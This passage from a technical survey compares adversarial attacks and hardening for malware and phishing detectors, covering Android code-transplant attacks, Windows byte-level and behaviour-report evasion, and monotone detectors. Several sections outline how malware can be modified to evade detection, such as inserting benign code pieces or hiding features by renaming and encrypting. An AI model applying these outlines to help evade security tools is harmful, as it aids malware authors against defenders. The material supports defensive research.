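Simonetto and colleagues tested whether hardening that takes little compute protects against CAA. They trained five kinds of neural network against ordinary PGD, which doesn't enforce any of the rules. Robustness rose in most cases, but by very different amounts. On loan data, the robustness of a network called RLN rose from 0% to 63.0%, while that of another, VIME, rose only from 2.4% to 10.4%. The robustness of a third, STG, fell from 53.6% to 12.1% because the training also ruined its accuracy on ordinary applications. The data, rules and attacks were the same for each network, so whether hardening worked depended on the choice of network. The different results for botnets and malware in the three-domain study might likewise be partly due to using a neural network for one and a random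 forest for the other.

The phishing results look best, with gains for all five networks. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, a benchmark of more than 200 such evaluations, give accuracy and detection rates from which one can work out the false alarms:

| Network | Robustness to CAA before hardening | After | False alarms before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 8.9% | 56.7% | 6% | 8% |
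| RLN | 10.8% | 56.2% | 6% | 9% |
| VIME | 49.5% | 69.8% | 7% | 8% |
| STG | 58.0% | 90.0% | 9% | 22% |
| TabNet | 11.0% | 91.8% | 5% | 59% |

The two highest scores came with the most false alarms. TabNet caught 91.8% of disguised phishing links partly because it also labeled most legitimate links as phishing, and its robustness still dropped to zero when Simonetto and colleagues raised the distance limit tenfold. The first three networks are better evidence of transfer because they gained 20 to 48 points while their false alarm rates rose by one to three points.

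The botnet results are another reason to be careful with FENCE's 100%. On the CTU data, CAPGD failed against all five networks even before hardening. The slower search did better. Simonetto and colleagues found that RLN withstood 94% of attacks when the search ran for 100 rounds, less than 40% at 200 and none at 1,000. FENCE follows gradients, as CAPGD does, so a detector may stop it only by making the gradient hard to follow. However, PGD hardening raised VIME's robustness to CAA on the botnet data from 40.8% to 94.0%, and CAA includes 100 rounds of search.

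Simonetto and colleagues also included the Windows malware data from the three-domain study. Their five networks withstood between 93% and 97% of CAA's attacks without hardening, so the researchers dropped the dataset from their work on defences. AIMED evaded the random forest on the same data in almost a quarter of cases. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the classifiers differ. But a defender who had tested only with CAA would have seen no need for protection, which fits the suspicion that small, rule-abiding changes don't reproduce what AIMED does.

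### Whether rules improve the training

In tests on Windows malware and botnet traffic, hardening on constrained examples gave little or no more robustness than hardening on impossible ones, though one might expect it to work better. The most direct test is the pair of MoEvA2 runs on Windows malware, where the rules raised the share of valid examples from 2% to 100% but changed robustness to AIMED by only 0.4 points, about four programs. On botnet traffic, hardening with FENCE's rules gave no more robustness than PGD and lowered accuracy somewhat. The later work on tabular data can't answer this question, because its networks were hardened with plain PGD and none were trained on constrained attacks for comparison.

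Two attacks that follow the same rules can also differ greatly in strength. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) introduced CPGD and MoEvA2. When Simonetto and colleagues ran them against the RLN network on loan data, CPGD left the network's accuracy at 68.3%, the same as with no attack, while MoEvA2 cut it to 0.8%. Training the network on CPGD's examples would probably have done little to protect it from those MoEvA2 finds.

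The rules are often incomplete. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, found 14 studies that used rules written by hand from knowledge of the field. It warns that poor rules can let invalid examples through or restrict the attack too much. *CaFA* (2025) instead extracts rules from the data, and reports more successful valid attacks than PGD, CPGD or MoEvA2. But a pattern that holds in every past example may not be a real requirement, and an attacker could then break it. Attacks may also follow their rules only approximately. On loan data, the method in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) produced examples that fooled the classifier as well as CAPGD's did and followed the rules far more closely.

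But rules did help in the PDF experiments, where holding the conserved features fixed raised robustness to EvadeML by 25 to 30 points. The difference may lie in the kind of error each proxy attack made, since a rule can only remove vectors from those the proxy may produce. The unrestricted PDF attack could delete the script, and a rule against this pushed it towards disguises that real malware can use. The Windows attacks never produced vectors near the region that AIMED reaches, and forbidding some of the vectors they did produce couldn't move them there.

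## Android malware detectors tested with feature changes and with real apps

Sec-SVM is an Android malware detector designed so that evading it would take many feature changes. Its design assumes an idealised attacker, for whom each feature change takes effort. Researchers have since attacked Sec-SVM and other Android detectors with code taken from working apps, where the effort per feature is very different.

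### DREBIN and Sec-SVM

An Android app package contains compiled code and a manifest, which declares the app's components and the permissions it requests. DREBIN, a detector from 2014 that is still the standard baseline, reads both without running the app. Each feature is 1 if the app contains a particular item, such as a permission, a call to a sensitive system function or a web address, and 0 if it doesn't. The 75,000 training apps used in *DeepTrust* produced 1,461,078 features, nearly all of them 0 for any given app.

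DREBIN's classifier is a linear SVM. An app's score is the sum of the weights of the features it has, plus a constant, and DREBIN flags the app if the score is above 0. Suppose a malicious app scores s, and the attacker pays 1 for each feature changed. Changing feature i lowers the score by at most |wᵢ|, so the attacker starts with the features that have the largest weights. If no weight is larger than k, then

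changes needed ≥ s / k

Sec-SVM caps the feature weights during training, which spreads the weight over many features, so an attacker has to change more of them. If an app scores 3 and the attacker can add features with weights of −1, evasion takes three changes. With weights capped at 0.2 in magnitude, it takes at least 15. Sec-SVM defends against the same attacker as feature-space hardening does, but without adversarial retraining.

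The cap makes evasion harder only if malware still scores well above 0. If every weight shrank to a fifth of its size, s would shrink too, and evasion would take as many changes as before. To score 3 with weights of at most 0.2 and a constant of 0, an app needs at least 15 features that count towards malware. Malware with only a few such features is therefore harder to catch. When Pierazzi and colleagues trained both detectors, DREBIN caught 5,330 of 5,952 unmodified malicious apps (90%) and Sec-SVM caught 4,108 (69%). The cap may not explain the whole difference, because their version of Sec-SVM had minor training problems and the two detectors may have raised different numbers of false alarms.

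### Adding code from benign apps

Pierazzi and colleagues attacked both detectors with real apps. They collected about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, a tenth of them malicious, and trained the detectors on two thirds of the apps. They split the apps at random instead of by date so that changes in malware over time wouldn't account for any evasion. The attacker knew everything about the detector, including its weights.

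In outline, the attack works as follows:

1. Pick the 500 features that count most strongly towards benign, and find benign apps that have them.
2. Cut out the code behind each feature, along with the other code it depends on. Insert each piece into an almost empty app to see which features it adds, and discard pieces that make an app look more malicious overall.
3. For a given malicious app, rank the pieces by how far they would lower its score, and select pieces until the predicted score is low enough.
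4. Insert the selected pieces together, and check that the detector labels the finished app benign.

The attack does not change the malicious code, and the code it inserts never runs. Pierazzi and colleagues also excluded any code that would add more than one permission, or any permission that Android classes as dangerous, because early versions of the attack had added a suspicious number of permissions.

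The low-confidence attack stopped as soon as the detector's score fell below 0, while the high-confidence attack continued until the score was typical of a benign app.

| Detector and attack | Apps attacked | Insertions that worked | Evasion among the resulting apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, low confidence | 5,330 | 89.5% | 100% |
| DREBIN, high confidence | 5,330 | 85.0% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM, low confidence | 4,108 | 80.4% | 100% |
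| Sec-SVM, high confidence | 4,108 | 73.3% | 100% |

Pierazzi and colleagues left failed insertions out of the success rate because the failures came from bugs in the research software that modified the apps. Counting them as failed attacks would put evasion robustness against the low-confidence attack at about 20% for Sec-SVM and about 10% for DREBIN.

Sec-SVM did force the attacker to change more features, over 50 on average. An earlier attack on Android malware detectors allowed at most 20 changes, and under that limit Sec-SVM would probably have looked much more robust. But inserting the code for these changes usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes. The apps that evaded Sec-SVM were somewhat larger and more complex than those that evaded DREBIN, but nearly all stayed within the normal range for benign apps.

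### One insertion, many features

A piece of code usually brings several features with it, including the side effects described earlier. The attacker pays for each insertion, whereas Sec-SVM's designers assumed a price for each feature. Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, use a notation that makes the difference easy to see. They list the edits available to the attacker and record their effects in a matrix E. The entry Eᵢⱼ is 1 if edit j adds feature i, −1 if it hides that feature, and 0 if it does neither. For a linear detector, edit j then changes the score by

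Σᵢ wᵢ Eᵢⱼ

Sec-SVM limits each weight wᵢ but not this sum. With the weights capped at 0.2, an edit that adds ten benign-looking features can lower the score by 2. The app that scored 3 still needs at least 15 feature changes, but two such edits can make them.

Side effects can also work against the attacker. In an example from Scano and colleagues, the edit that seems best hides one feature but also adds another with a positive weight, which cancels the gain. An attacker who knows E avoids this edit. Side effects are usually hard to predict for software, but Scano and colleagues report that simple text matching is enough to fill in the matrix for DREBIN's features.

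A defender could cap the total weight of the features that each edit changes, instead of the weight of each feature. That would match the attacker's effort better, but only for edits the defender had listed.

The attack by Pierazzi and colleagues always succeeded, so we can't tell from it whether Sec-SVM slows attackers down. McFadden and colleagues tested this with attackers who could submit at most 20 versions of each app and learned only whether the detector flagged each one. Each attacker planned its changes on a copy of the detector trained on other data, and all of them took code pieces from the same collection. The table gives evasion robustness, averaged over three sets of features.

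| How the attacker chooses code to insert | Linear SVM | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 26% | 46% |
| Tree search (AdvDroidZero) | 27% | 46% |
| Random picks, kept if they lower the score (EvadeDroid) | 16% | 27% |
| Largest effect first (from Pierazzi and colleagues) | 1% | 1% |
| Learned strategy (REPLICANT) | 1% | 2% |

Spreading the weights made careless attacks less successful but had almost no effect on the two best attacks. When no single feature is decisive, a random insertion is less likely to succeed. An attacker who ranks pieces by their total effect can still find the ones that add many useful features at once.

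### The same detectors in two competitions

A benchmark used for a 2025 competition allows a more direct comparison because it tests the same detectors with feature changes in one track and modified apps in another. *DeepTrust* describes the benchmark and the detector that won the feature-change track. The training data are apps from 2017 to 2019, and the test data for these two tracks are 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022.

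Both attacks use a genetic search to lower the detector's score. In the feature-change track, the attacker knows the features and may change 25, 50 or 100 of them, although some kinds of feature can only be added. In the real-app track, the attacker adds items found in benign apps or disguises parts of the malware, and may change at most 100 features. The software first tries each modification on the app and drops any that prevents the app from building.

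The table gives the share of all 1,250 malicious apps that each detector caught, so the first column shows the highest share that the detector could be expected to keep catching under attack.

| Detector | No attack | 25 features | 50 features | 100 features | Real modified apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Sec-SVM | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
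| SVM-CB | 75.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| C-PCT | 59.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% | 77.7% |

SVM-CB is a linear detector that limits the weights of features whose usefulness changes over time. C-PCT is a neural network updated on successive batches of apps, and each new version is trained to repeat the previous version's correct predictions. Neither was designed to stop evasion.

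Sec-SVM did better than DREBIN in both tracks, so some of its protection carried over to real apps, but it still missed 88% of the modified malware. The detectors ranked in a fairly similar order in both tracks, except for C-PCT. It came fourth of five at 100 feature changes but second on real apps, where it caught three times as much malware as Sec-SVM. A defender who had used only the feature-change test would have chosen Sec-SVM over C-PCT.

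Every detector caught more of the real modified apps than of the vectors with 100 changes. The attacker in the real-app track didn't know the features, had fewer possible moves, and had to build an app for every version it tried. Any of these could explain its lower success rate, and the benchmark changes them all at once, so the result doesn't show that real attackers are weaker. Pierazzi and colleagues, who knew the weights and could transplant code, had evaded Sec-SVM with every app they built.

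### How much of DeepTrust's result comes from hardening

DeepTrust lost only eight detections out of 979 when the malware was modified. It combines two neural networks, both adversarially trained with a feature-space attack. The attack flips the features each network is most sensitive to, up to 100 for one network and 75 for the other, but does not remove features that an app may need. This seems to be the best example so far of feature-space hardening that protects against real attacks.

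However, the two networks also make the attack's search difficult. DeepTrust flags an app if the more strongly hardened network gives it a score of at least 0.78 or the other gives it at least 0.5. It also flags apps that the first network scores between 0.5 and 0.78, unless another check clears them. The attacker has to lower both networks' scores but sees only one score at a time. Once the first score drops below 0.78, DeepTrust may report the second network's score instead, which can be higher. A search that keeps the lowest-scoring versions could then discard a change that was helping. An attacker who knew about the two networks could try to lower both scores together, but neither track included such an attacker.

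A detector can look robust because the attack searches badly. When McFadden and colleagues allowed 20 attempts per app, a detector called DRMD withstood about 75% of attacks that inserted the most effective code first, but only 10% of attacks that inserted the same pieces of code using a learned strategy.

The real-app attack may also work less well on neural networks. C-PCT, another neural network, kept about 60% of its detections on real modified apps without any hardening, while the three linear detectors kept between 5% and 16%.

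Simpler versions of DeepTrust, tested only against feature changes, give some idea of what each part contributes. With 25 features changed, an ordinary network caught 15% of the malware, a hardened one caught 31%, and a combination of the two in which either could flag an app caught 40%. Part of the gain came from flagging more apps in general, since false alarms rose from 0.4% to 1.1% and then to 1.7%. The final system's false alarm rate was just under 1%. Testing the simpler versions on the modified apps would show how much protection the hardening gives by itself.

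Too much hardening can also make the networks miss unmodified malware. In some of the most aggressive settings, they caught less than half of it. *DeepTrust* suggests that the training examples had become too unrealistic to learn from.

### Hardening with one attack and testing with another

McFadden and colleagues hardened seven detectors on transplanted code, which gives an idea of what direct hardening can achieve. They compared two training attacks using the same pieces of code. The greedy attack inserts the piece with the largest effect first, as in Pierazzi and colleagues' attack. REPLICANT learns by trial and error which piece to insert next, using a reward based on how far each insertion lowers the detector's score.

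Each detector went through 15 rounds of adversarial retraining. REPLICANT added every evasive example it found while learning, including those from its poor early attempts, so its examples were more varied. The researchers then ran both attacks on each hardened detector, using malware from the two years after the training period. The table shows each detector's evasion robustness.

| Detector | Hardened with REPLICANT: against REPLICANT | Against greedy | Hardened with greedy: against REPLICANT | Against greedy |
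|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 90% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Sec-SVM | 91% | 91% | 52% | 51% |
| Random forest | 98% | 96% | 23% | 92% |
| DeepDrebin | 93% | 83% | 88% | 86% |
| RAMDA | 84% | 86% | 13% | 80% |
| HCC | 82% | 49% | 74% | 53% |
| DRMD | 92% | 91% | 14% | 88% |
| Average | 90% | 84% | 38% | 64% |

Hardening with REPLICANT also protected most detectors against the greedy attack, but hardening with the greedy attack often failed to protect them against REPLICANT. For example, the random forest hardened with the greedy attack withstood 92% of greedy attacks but only 23% of REPLICANT's. The PDF detectors that learned to stop EvadeML similarly failed against other attacks, but here the failures occurred even though both attacks used the same material.

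Training on the greedy attack did not make the linear SVM more robust, even against that attack. The training probably reduced the weight of only the few pieces of code in each round's examples, so the attacker could still use thousands of others. Sec-SVM, which caps the weights so that no single piece of code matters as much, reached about 51% with the same training. Such a cap may therefore be more useful with retraining than alone.

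Hardening made the detectors perform worse on ordinary apps at first. McFadden and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which falls when a detector misses malware or raises false alarms. In the first month after training, hardening with REPLICANT lowered the average F1 score from 80 to 75, and Sec-SVM's score from 79 to 61. Over three years, the hardened detectors did slightly better on average than the originals, because the originals became outdated faster.

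### Code that the defender did not have

Both training attacks could use only the code in the researchers' collection. To test the detectors against an attacker with more code, McFadden and colleagues repeated the hardening with half of the collection, then gradually gave the attackers the other half. The detectors hardened with REPLICANT withstood 91% of REPLICANT's attacks when the attacker had the same half used in hardening, but only 9% when the attacker had the full collection.

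In terms of the coverage argument, the attacker had moved outside the set of vectors used in training. The defender's real code and strong search didn't help much against code the defender hadn't collected.

A feature-space attack might do better in this respect because it can switch on any feature that an app could add, without first finding the code for it. The PDF detectors hardened in feature space also held up better against unfamiliar attacks than those hardened with EvadeML. McFadden and colleagues didn't include a feature-space attack among their training methods, so we can't tell from their results whether the same is true for Android detectors. Testing DeepTrust's networks against both halves of the code collection would be a good way to find out.

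Regular updates can also undo some of a detector's hardening. Security companies retrain detectors on new apps because malware changes, and McFadden and colleagues simulated this with 400 newly labelled apps a month. Updates alone lowered a hardened detector's average robustness from 99.9% to 80.6%. Adding a round of adversarial retraining to each update kept it at 99.4%, with almost the same performance on ordinary apps. These figures are for fixed attack strategies learned before the updates, so an attacker who adapted to each new version would probably do better.

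### Do the modified apps still work?

Android researchers have often called an attack realizable because the modified apps can be built or started. Scano and colleagues argue that many of these apps no longer work properly. Moving code between apps also brings in a lot of supporting code, which can stop the new app from building or make it crash. In their example, using the method of Pierazzi and colleagues to add one web address also adds a whole class (a unit of program code) and a dummy version of a phone-related system component.

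An app that starts may still have lost its malicious function. Malware often works in the background and shows nothing on the screen, so a brief test can miss the damage. The studies in this section checked their apps in quite different ways:

| Study | Check on the modified app |
|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues | Installs and runs on a simulated phone |
| Benchmark in *DeepTrust* | Each modification allows the app to build |
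| McFadden and colleagues | Attacks use the known effects of code pieces on the features |
| Scano and colleagues | Runs on a real phone and makes the same kinds of system calls as the original |

Scano and colleagues rate the share of modified apps that still behave as before: low for the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, medium for AdvDroidZero and EvadeDroid, and high for attacks that make only a few small edits. However, they expect attacks with few edits to be less effective against detectors that use many kinds of features.

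Broken apps make a detector look weaker than it is, because a harmless app that evades it counts as a successful attack. Sec-SVM's true robustness to the transplant attack may therefore be well above the 0% that Pierazzi and colleagues reported. The number of feature changes might also be a better measure of the attacker's effort than their conclusion suggests. If each insertion has a 2% chance of breaking the app, 90% of apps survive five insertions but only 67% survive 20. In the low-confidence attack, failed insertions were indeed more common against Sec-SVM (20%) than against DREBIN (10%).

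That protection lasts only as long as the attacker's software is unreliable, and an attacker can also try again with different code when an app breaks. DroidBreaker, Scano and colleagues' attack, makes small edits and first rules out those that prevent the app from building. To test the result, the researchers run the original and modified apps through the same interactions on a phone and compare their system calls. They report high evasion rates against four detectors after few attempts, and about half as many detections by the commercial scanners on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. Their check is much stricter than earlier ones, but malware that stays inactive during the test could still pass even if the edits broke its payload.

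DroidBreaker can also hide features that the malware needs by renaming components, encrypting web addresses and calling system functions indirectly. The app still does the same thing, but the detector no longer picks up those features. The transplant attacks used by McFadden and colleagues only add features, so a detector hardened with them is not trained on malware whose usual features have disappeared. Hiding features also defeats a rule that assumes a feature must stay because the malware depends on it, as happened when attackers wrote PDF script names in hexadecimal.

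## Windows malware detectors hardened with real program changes

Hardening in feature space did nothing to stop the AIMED attack from evading a detector that summarises Windows programs in 24,222 features. Other Windows detectors instead read either a program's raw bytes or a record of what it does when it runs. Researchers have hardened both kinds by training them on changes that could be made to a program without breaking it. This protected them well against the changes used in training, but less well against others.

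### Feature changes in bytes and in behaviour

MalConv, a neural network that detects malware, reads up to 2 MB of a program file and treats each byte as a feature, for a total of up to about two million features with 256 possible values each. The network converts each byte into eight numbers. A gradient-based attack adjusts those numbers, then picks the byte value whose numbers are closest to the adjusted ones.

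Any sequence of bytes can be saved as a file, so an attacker can easily find a file that matches the altered features, but it will rarely work. Overwriting one byte can turn an instruction into a different one, and adding a byte in the middle of a program can leave its internal addresses pointing to the wrong places.

Behavioural detectors run a program in a sandbox and classify a record of what it did. The record may list the files and registry keys (Windows settings) the program used, or its API calls in order. Feature changes are changes to this record, and most are impossible for working malware because they remove a call it needs or contradict another entry. For example, a program can't run a file under one name if it saved that file under another.

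### Training a raw-byte detector on working programs

Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, hardened MalConv with three attacks designed to keep the program working:

- In-place replacement (IPR) rewrites instructions without making the file longer. It can replace "add 24" with "subtract −24", for instance, or reorder instructions that don't depend on each other.
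- Displacement (Disp) moves a block of instructions to another part of the program and connects it with jumps. It fills the gap with instructions that have no effect.
- The Kreuk attack, named after its lead author, adds bytes to the end of the file, where they never run.

All three attacks use the detector's gradient to choose changes that make the program look benign. Disp and Kreuk can enlarge the file by at most 1%, 3% or 5%, depending on the setting.

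Training was at first too slow to be practical. An IPR attack took an average of 4,424 seconds, so generating the 220,000 examples needed for one pass through the training data would have taken about 31 years. The researchers sped up the code, ran more than 140 attacks at a time on 13 servers, and limited IPR and Disp to between one and ten rounds of edits per program instead of the usual 200. One pass then took between one and ten days.

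Lucas and colleagues tested the detectors with attacks of up to 200 rounds on 100 malicious programs not used in training. An attack succeeded if it brought the program's score below the threshold at which that detector flagged 0.1% of benign files. Because they recalculated this threshold for each detector, a detector couldn't appear more robust just by giving every file a higher score. The PDF and botnet tests didn't rule this out.

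### Weak versions of an attack are often enough

Training on the short attacks protected well against the long ones. The original detector withstood 10% of Disp attacks. Training on one round of Disp raised this to 70%, and training on ten rounds raised it to 91%, although each ten-round example took almost four times as long to make. For IPR, robustness rose from 74% to 82% with one round and to 93% with ten. Training on Disp attacks that enlarged the file by only 1% protected almost as well as training on all three sizes.

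Random edits of the same kinds helped much less. Training on random displacements raised robustness to Disp from 10% to only 22%, while training on displacements chosen with the gradient raised it to 87%. Random IPR edits gave no protection. So the training attack can stop early, but it has to target the detector's weaknesses. It probably also has to search for edits in a similar way to the real attack. On Android, hardening with a greedy attack often failed against REPLICANT, which inserted the same pieces of code but chose them with a different strategy.

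Training on larger changes could even do harm. When the researchers trained on Kreuk attacks of all three sizes, the detector caught only 17% of unmodified malware at the 0.1% false-alarm rate, down from 96%. It also became easier to evade, because keeping false alarms rare required a threshold so high that even obvious malware often scored below it.

### How far the protection spread

*Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared the most robust detector from each kind of training. The table shows each detector's robustness to evasion by IPR and by the 5% versions of Disp and Kreuk, and the researchers' estimates of total processor time.

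| Trained on | Against IPR | Against Disp | Against Kreuk | Unmodified malware caught | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 74% | 1% | 5% | 96% | – |
| IPR | 93% | 12% | 6% | 96% | 341 days |
| Disp | 87% | 89% | 29% | 93% | 117 days |
| Kreuk | 81% | 20% | 50% | 87% | 6 days |
| All three | 87% | 79% | 67% | 91% | 173 days |

Training on IPR took the most compute and gave almost no protection against Kreuk. Training on Disp protected against a much wider range of attacks, perhaps because Disp both rearranges code, as IPR does, and inserts blocks of evasive bytes, as Kreuk does. The PDF detectors hardened with EvadeML had a similar weakness to the IPR-trained detector, often failing against other attacks. Training on all three attacks produced the best all-round detector, but its detection rate on unmodified malware was 5 percentage points lower than the original detector's.

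The 2023 study also tested this combined training against unfamiliar edits, such as renaming a program's sections or invalidating its checksum. Some protection carried over, with the hardened detector withstanding 49% of these attacks, compared with 23% for the original. The true robustness of both detectors may be higher, because five of the seven kinds of edit sometimes broke the program.

### Training on programs that don't run

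Lucas and colleagues also tried hardening with a feature-space attack called Greedy. It finds the bytes that most affect the detector's decision and overwrites them with evasive values, without checking whether the program still runs. This raised average robustness to Disp from 10% to 33% and to Kreuk from 16% to 46%, but reduced detection of unmodified malware from 96% to 86%.

In the 2024 study, the researchers turned Greedy into GreedyBlock, which groups the evasive bytes in one to five continuous blocks, as Disp and Kreuk tend to do. They altered one file per training batch instead of half the files, tried smaller changes, and trained for up to three passes through the data. They also added dropout, which randomly blanks part of the network's input during training so that the network can't rely on a few bytes.

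The best GreedyBlock detector withstood 90% of IPR attacks, 84% of the 5% Disp attacks and 83% of the 5% Kreuk attacks. It caught as much unmodified malware as the original detector and took about 11 days to train. Hardening a detector with all three real attacks took about 16 times as long, and its weakest result was 67%, so hardening with broken programs worked better.

This comparison favours GreedyBlock. Lucas and colleagues picked the best of 375 detectors using the same attacks and the same 100 programs that produced its final scores, which probably inflates them somewhat. The detectors trained on real attacks also lacked the added dropout, so the difference can't be attributed to GreedyBlock alone. A fairer test would add dropout to the real-attack training, then run attacks that weren't used to choose the detector.

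Still, selection alone probably can't explain a 16-point gap. GreedyBlock's files don't work, but like the real attacks, they contain blocks of bytes chosen to look benign. They also take much less time to make, so the defender can train for longer. However, the designers knew which real attacks they had to imitate, an advantage a defender wouldn't have against an unknown attack.

### Reinforcement learning on behaviour reports

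Gradient-based hardening gave a behavioural detector very little protection in *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024). The detector is a neural network of a type that a well-known commercial antivirus uses. It reads a sandbox report with 13 categories, including files, registry keys, commands and the API functions that the program looked up.

Their method, AutoRobust, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Training works as follows:

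1. The agent chooses whether to add or replace an entry in a malware report, which category to change, and what kind of text to use, such as a random string or a word common in benign reports.
2. The software makes the change if the rules allow it. If a file gets a new name, for example, the software also changes that name in every command that refers to it.
3. The agent earns a reward for lowering the malware score. It keeps going until the report evades the detector or the agent reaches its limit of 1,000 or 2,000 changes.
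4. The researchers add the altered reports to the training data, retrain the detector, and start again with a new agent. They do this 15 times.

The rules allow additions in every category and replacements in every category except API functions, but forbid deletions. For comparison, the researchers hardened another copy of the detector with a conventional gradient-based attack. They then trained new agents to attack each detector, using reports new to both the agents and the detectors. The table gives evasion robustness for the detector that separates malware from benign programs.

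| Hardening | Up to 1,000 changes | Up to 2,000 changes | Accuracy on unmodified reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% | 19.8% | 99.0% |
| Gradient-based | 27.8% | 28.2% | 99.1% |
| AutoRobust | 100% | 98.4% | 99.1% |

The result was even clearer for a second detector, which also identifies the malware family and withstood at most 0.5% of attacks after gradient-based hardening but at least 99.5% after AutoRobust. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues think the gradient led to changes that were impossible in a real program or would serve no purpose there.

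The experiment doesn't show that realism alone made the difference. AutoRobust used the same permitted changes and the same kind of agent in training and testing, whereas the gradient-based attack shared neither with the test. Training on an agent that wasn't limited to the permitted changes would help separate the effect of realistic changes from that of matching the test.

AutoRobust also never modified a program during training, despite the paper's subtitle, *RL-based Hardening through the Problem Space*. Each sandbox run takes 150 seconds, so the researchers estimated that training on real programs would take about seven years, while editing the reports took 45 hours. They built a prototype that made similar changes by intercepting system calls inside the sandbox, and checked by hand that a few pieces of malware still worked. In this report's terms, AutoRobust is a feature-space attack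 constrained by carefully chosen rules, and its near-perfect scores measure robustness to that attack.

Whether the protection would hold against real malware depends on which changes attackers can make. The researchers ruled out deletions because these would require rewriting the source code, but malware authors often have their source code. All the malware also came from three families, chosen because they act maliciously even without an internet connection. More varied malware might be harder to distinguish from benign programs once an agent has disguised it.

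The hardened detectors seemed to learn something useful about malware. Analysis of their decisions showed they relied less on files and more on API functions, the one category whose entries the agent couldn't replace. Tong and colleagues had to find the features that PDF malware needs by deleting objects one at a time, whereas AutoRobust pushed the detector towards such features through training.

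Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also offer a theoretical guarantee. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for each evasion and 0 for each failure, and the best possible agent averages 1 − p, then the detector is robust with probability p. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the average reward is the share of attacks that succeed. The guarantee is hard to use because training may not find the best possible agent. A stronger agent could succeed more often, so the detector's measured robustness is an upper limit on its true robustness.

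### From an altered call sequence to a running program

Editing a record of a program's API calls is easier than changing the program so that it produces the edited record. Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) measured this difference in *Tarallo* for a neural network that takes sequences of these calls as input. Their attack runs the malware in a sandbox, records its calls, and finds where extra calls would best disguise the sequence. It then inserts code into the program to make those calls and runs the program again.

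When the attack added at most 20% more calls, 97% to 98% of the recorded sequences evaded the detector. It added about 30 calls on average, while an earlier method needed more than 200.

The modified programs evaded the detector less often at first. The simpler version of the attack runs the malware several times and bases its changes on the longest sequence of calls. When the researchers ran the modified programs, only 57% of runs (806 of 1,414) evaded the detector, even though the attack had added an average of about 406 calls. The paper's highest reported success rate for running programs, 99%, comes from a subgroup of 73 runs.

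Part of the loss arises because malware's calls vary between runs, depending on timing, the state of the computer, and sometimes deliberate randomness. If the attack inserts a call before the malware opens a certain file, that call won't happen in a run where the malware doesn't open the file. The planned sequence may also include functions that the original program doesn't import.

A second version of the attack looks for insertions that work on several recorded runs at once. It evaded the detector in 87% of runs (629 of 723) with at most 5% more calls, so planning for varied behaviour recovered much of the loss. In testing, 89% of modified programs kept their original behaviour, and the true share may be higher because some of the differences could be normal variation between runs.

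Digregorio and colleagues did not harden a detector, but their results suggest that a defender who trains on edited call sequences should use several runs of each program. Running suspicious programs more than once would also help. If each run had an independent 87% chance of evading the detector, only 66% of programs would evade it in all three of three runs. The real benefit would probably be smaller, since a program that evades once is more likely to do so again. Each extra run in their sandbox could also take up to five minutes.

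AutoRobust's reports should be less sensitive to this problem, because they list each entry once, without regard to order. But if the malware doesn't open a file on a particular run, that file will still be missing from the report. Real attackers may therefore succeed less often than AutoRobust's agent did against the unhardened detector, unless they use changes that AutoRobust's rules forbid.

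## Malware detectors with guarantees built into their features

Because detectors hardened on one set of program edits often failed against another, some researchers have stopped looking for a good proxy attack. They list the kinds of change an attacker can easily make, then choose features and a model for which they can prove that no such change hides a detected file. This is the coverage argument again, but the attacker's abilities define the set of permitted vectors, which needn't have a distance limit.

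### Scores that cannot fall

A detector is monotone if raising a feature never lowers its score. Write x ≤ x′ when every feature is at least as large in x′ as in x. Then the detector f is monotone if

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′)

The toy PDF detector described earlier gives 3 points for a script and 1 for odd metadata, subtracts 1 for each benign object, and flags scores above 0. It isn't monotone, because adding benign objects lowers the score. Suppose the defender sets the weight on benign objects to 0. Malware with a script and odd metadata then scores 4, even if the attacker adds a thousand fonts. But a harmless form with a script and five fonts, which used to score −2, now scores 3 and is flagged. If the defender lets such forms through by flagging only scores above 3, the attacker can evade detection by cleaning up the metadata instead of adding anything.

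The guarantee also requires that additions to the file never lower a feature. Additions can lower a proportion, though not a count. If 200 of a program's 1,000 readable characters are digits, adding 1,000 letters cuts the share of digits from 20% to 10%. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) state in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that if the permitted edits never lower a feature and the model is monotone, no sequence of those edits can evade it.

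The same idea works for detectors that watch a program run. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, each new line in the program's activity log can only raise the score, so malware can't lower it by adding harmless-looking activity.

### Choosing features that move one way

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, went through the features of an existing Windows detector and asked in which direction an attacker could easily change each one. They kept all or part of 8 of its 13 categories and redesigned several features:

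- An attacker can import a library function without using it, but removing an import may break the malware. Since it is easy to switch between two ways of importing the same library, one feature covers both.
- An attacker can remove a trusted company's digital signature but can't forge one, so the feature is 1 when the signature is missing.
- Packers are tools that hide a program's contents. Attackers can easily switch packers, so a single feature records whether the program uses any.

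They dropped features such as internet addresses, which an attacker can change at will.

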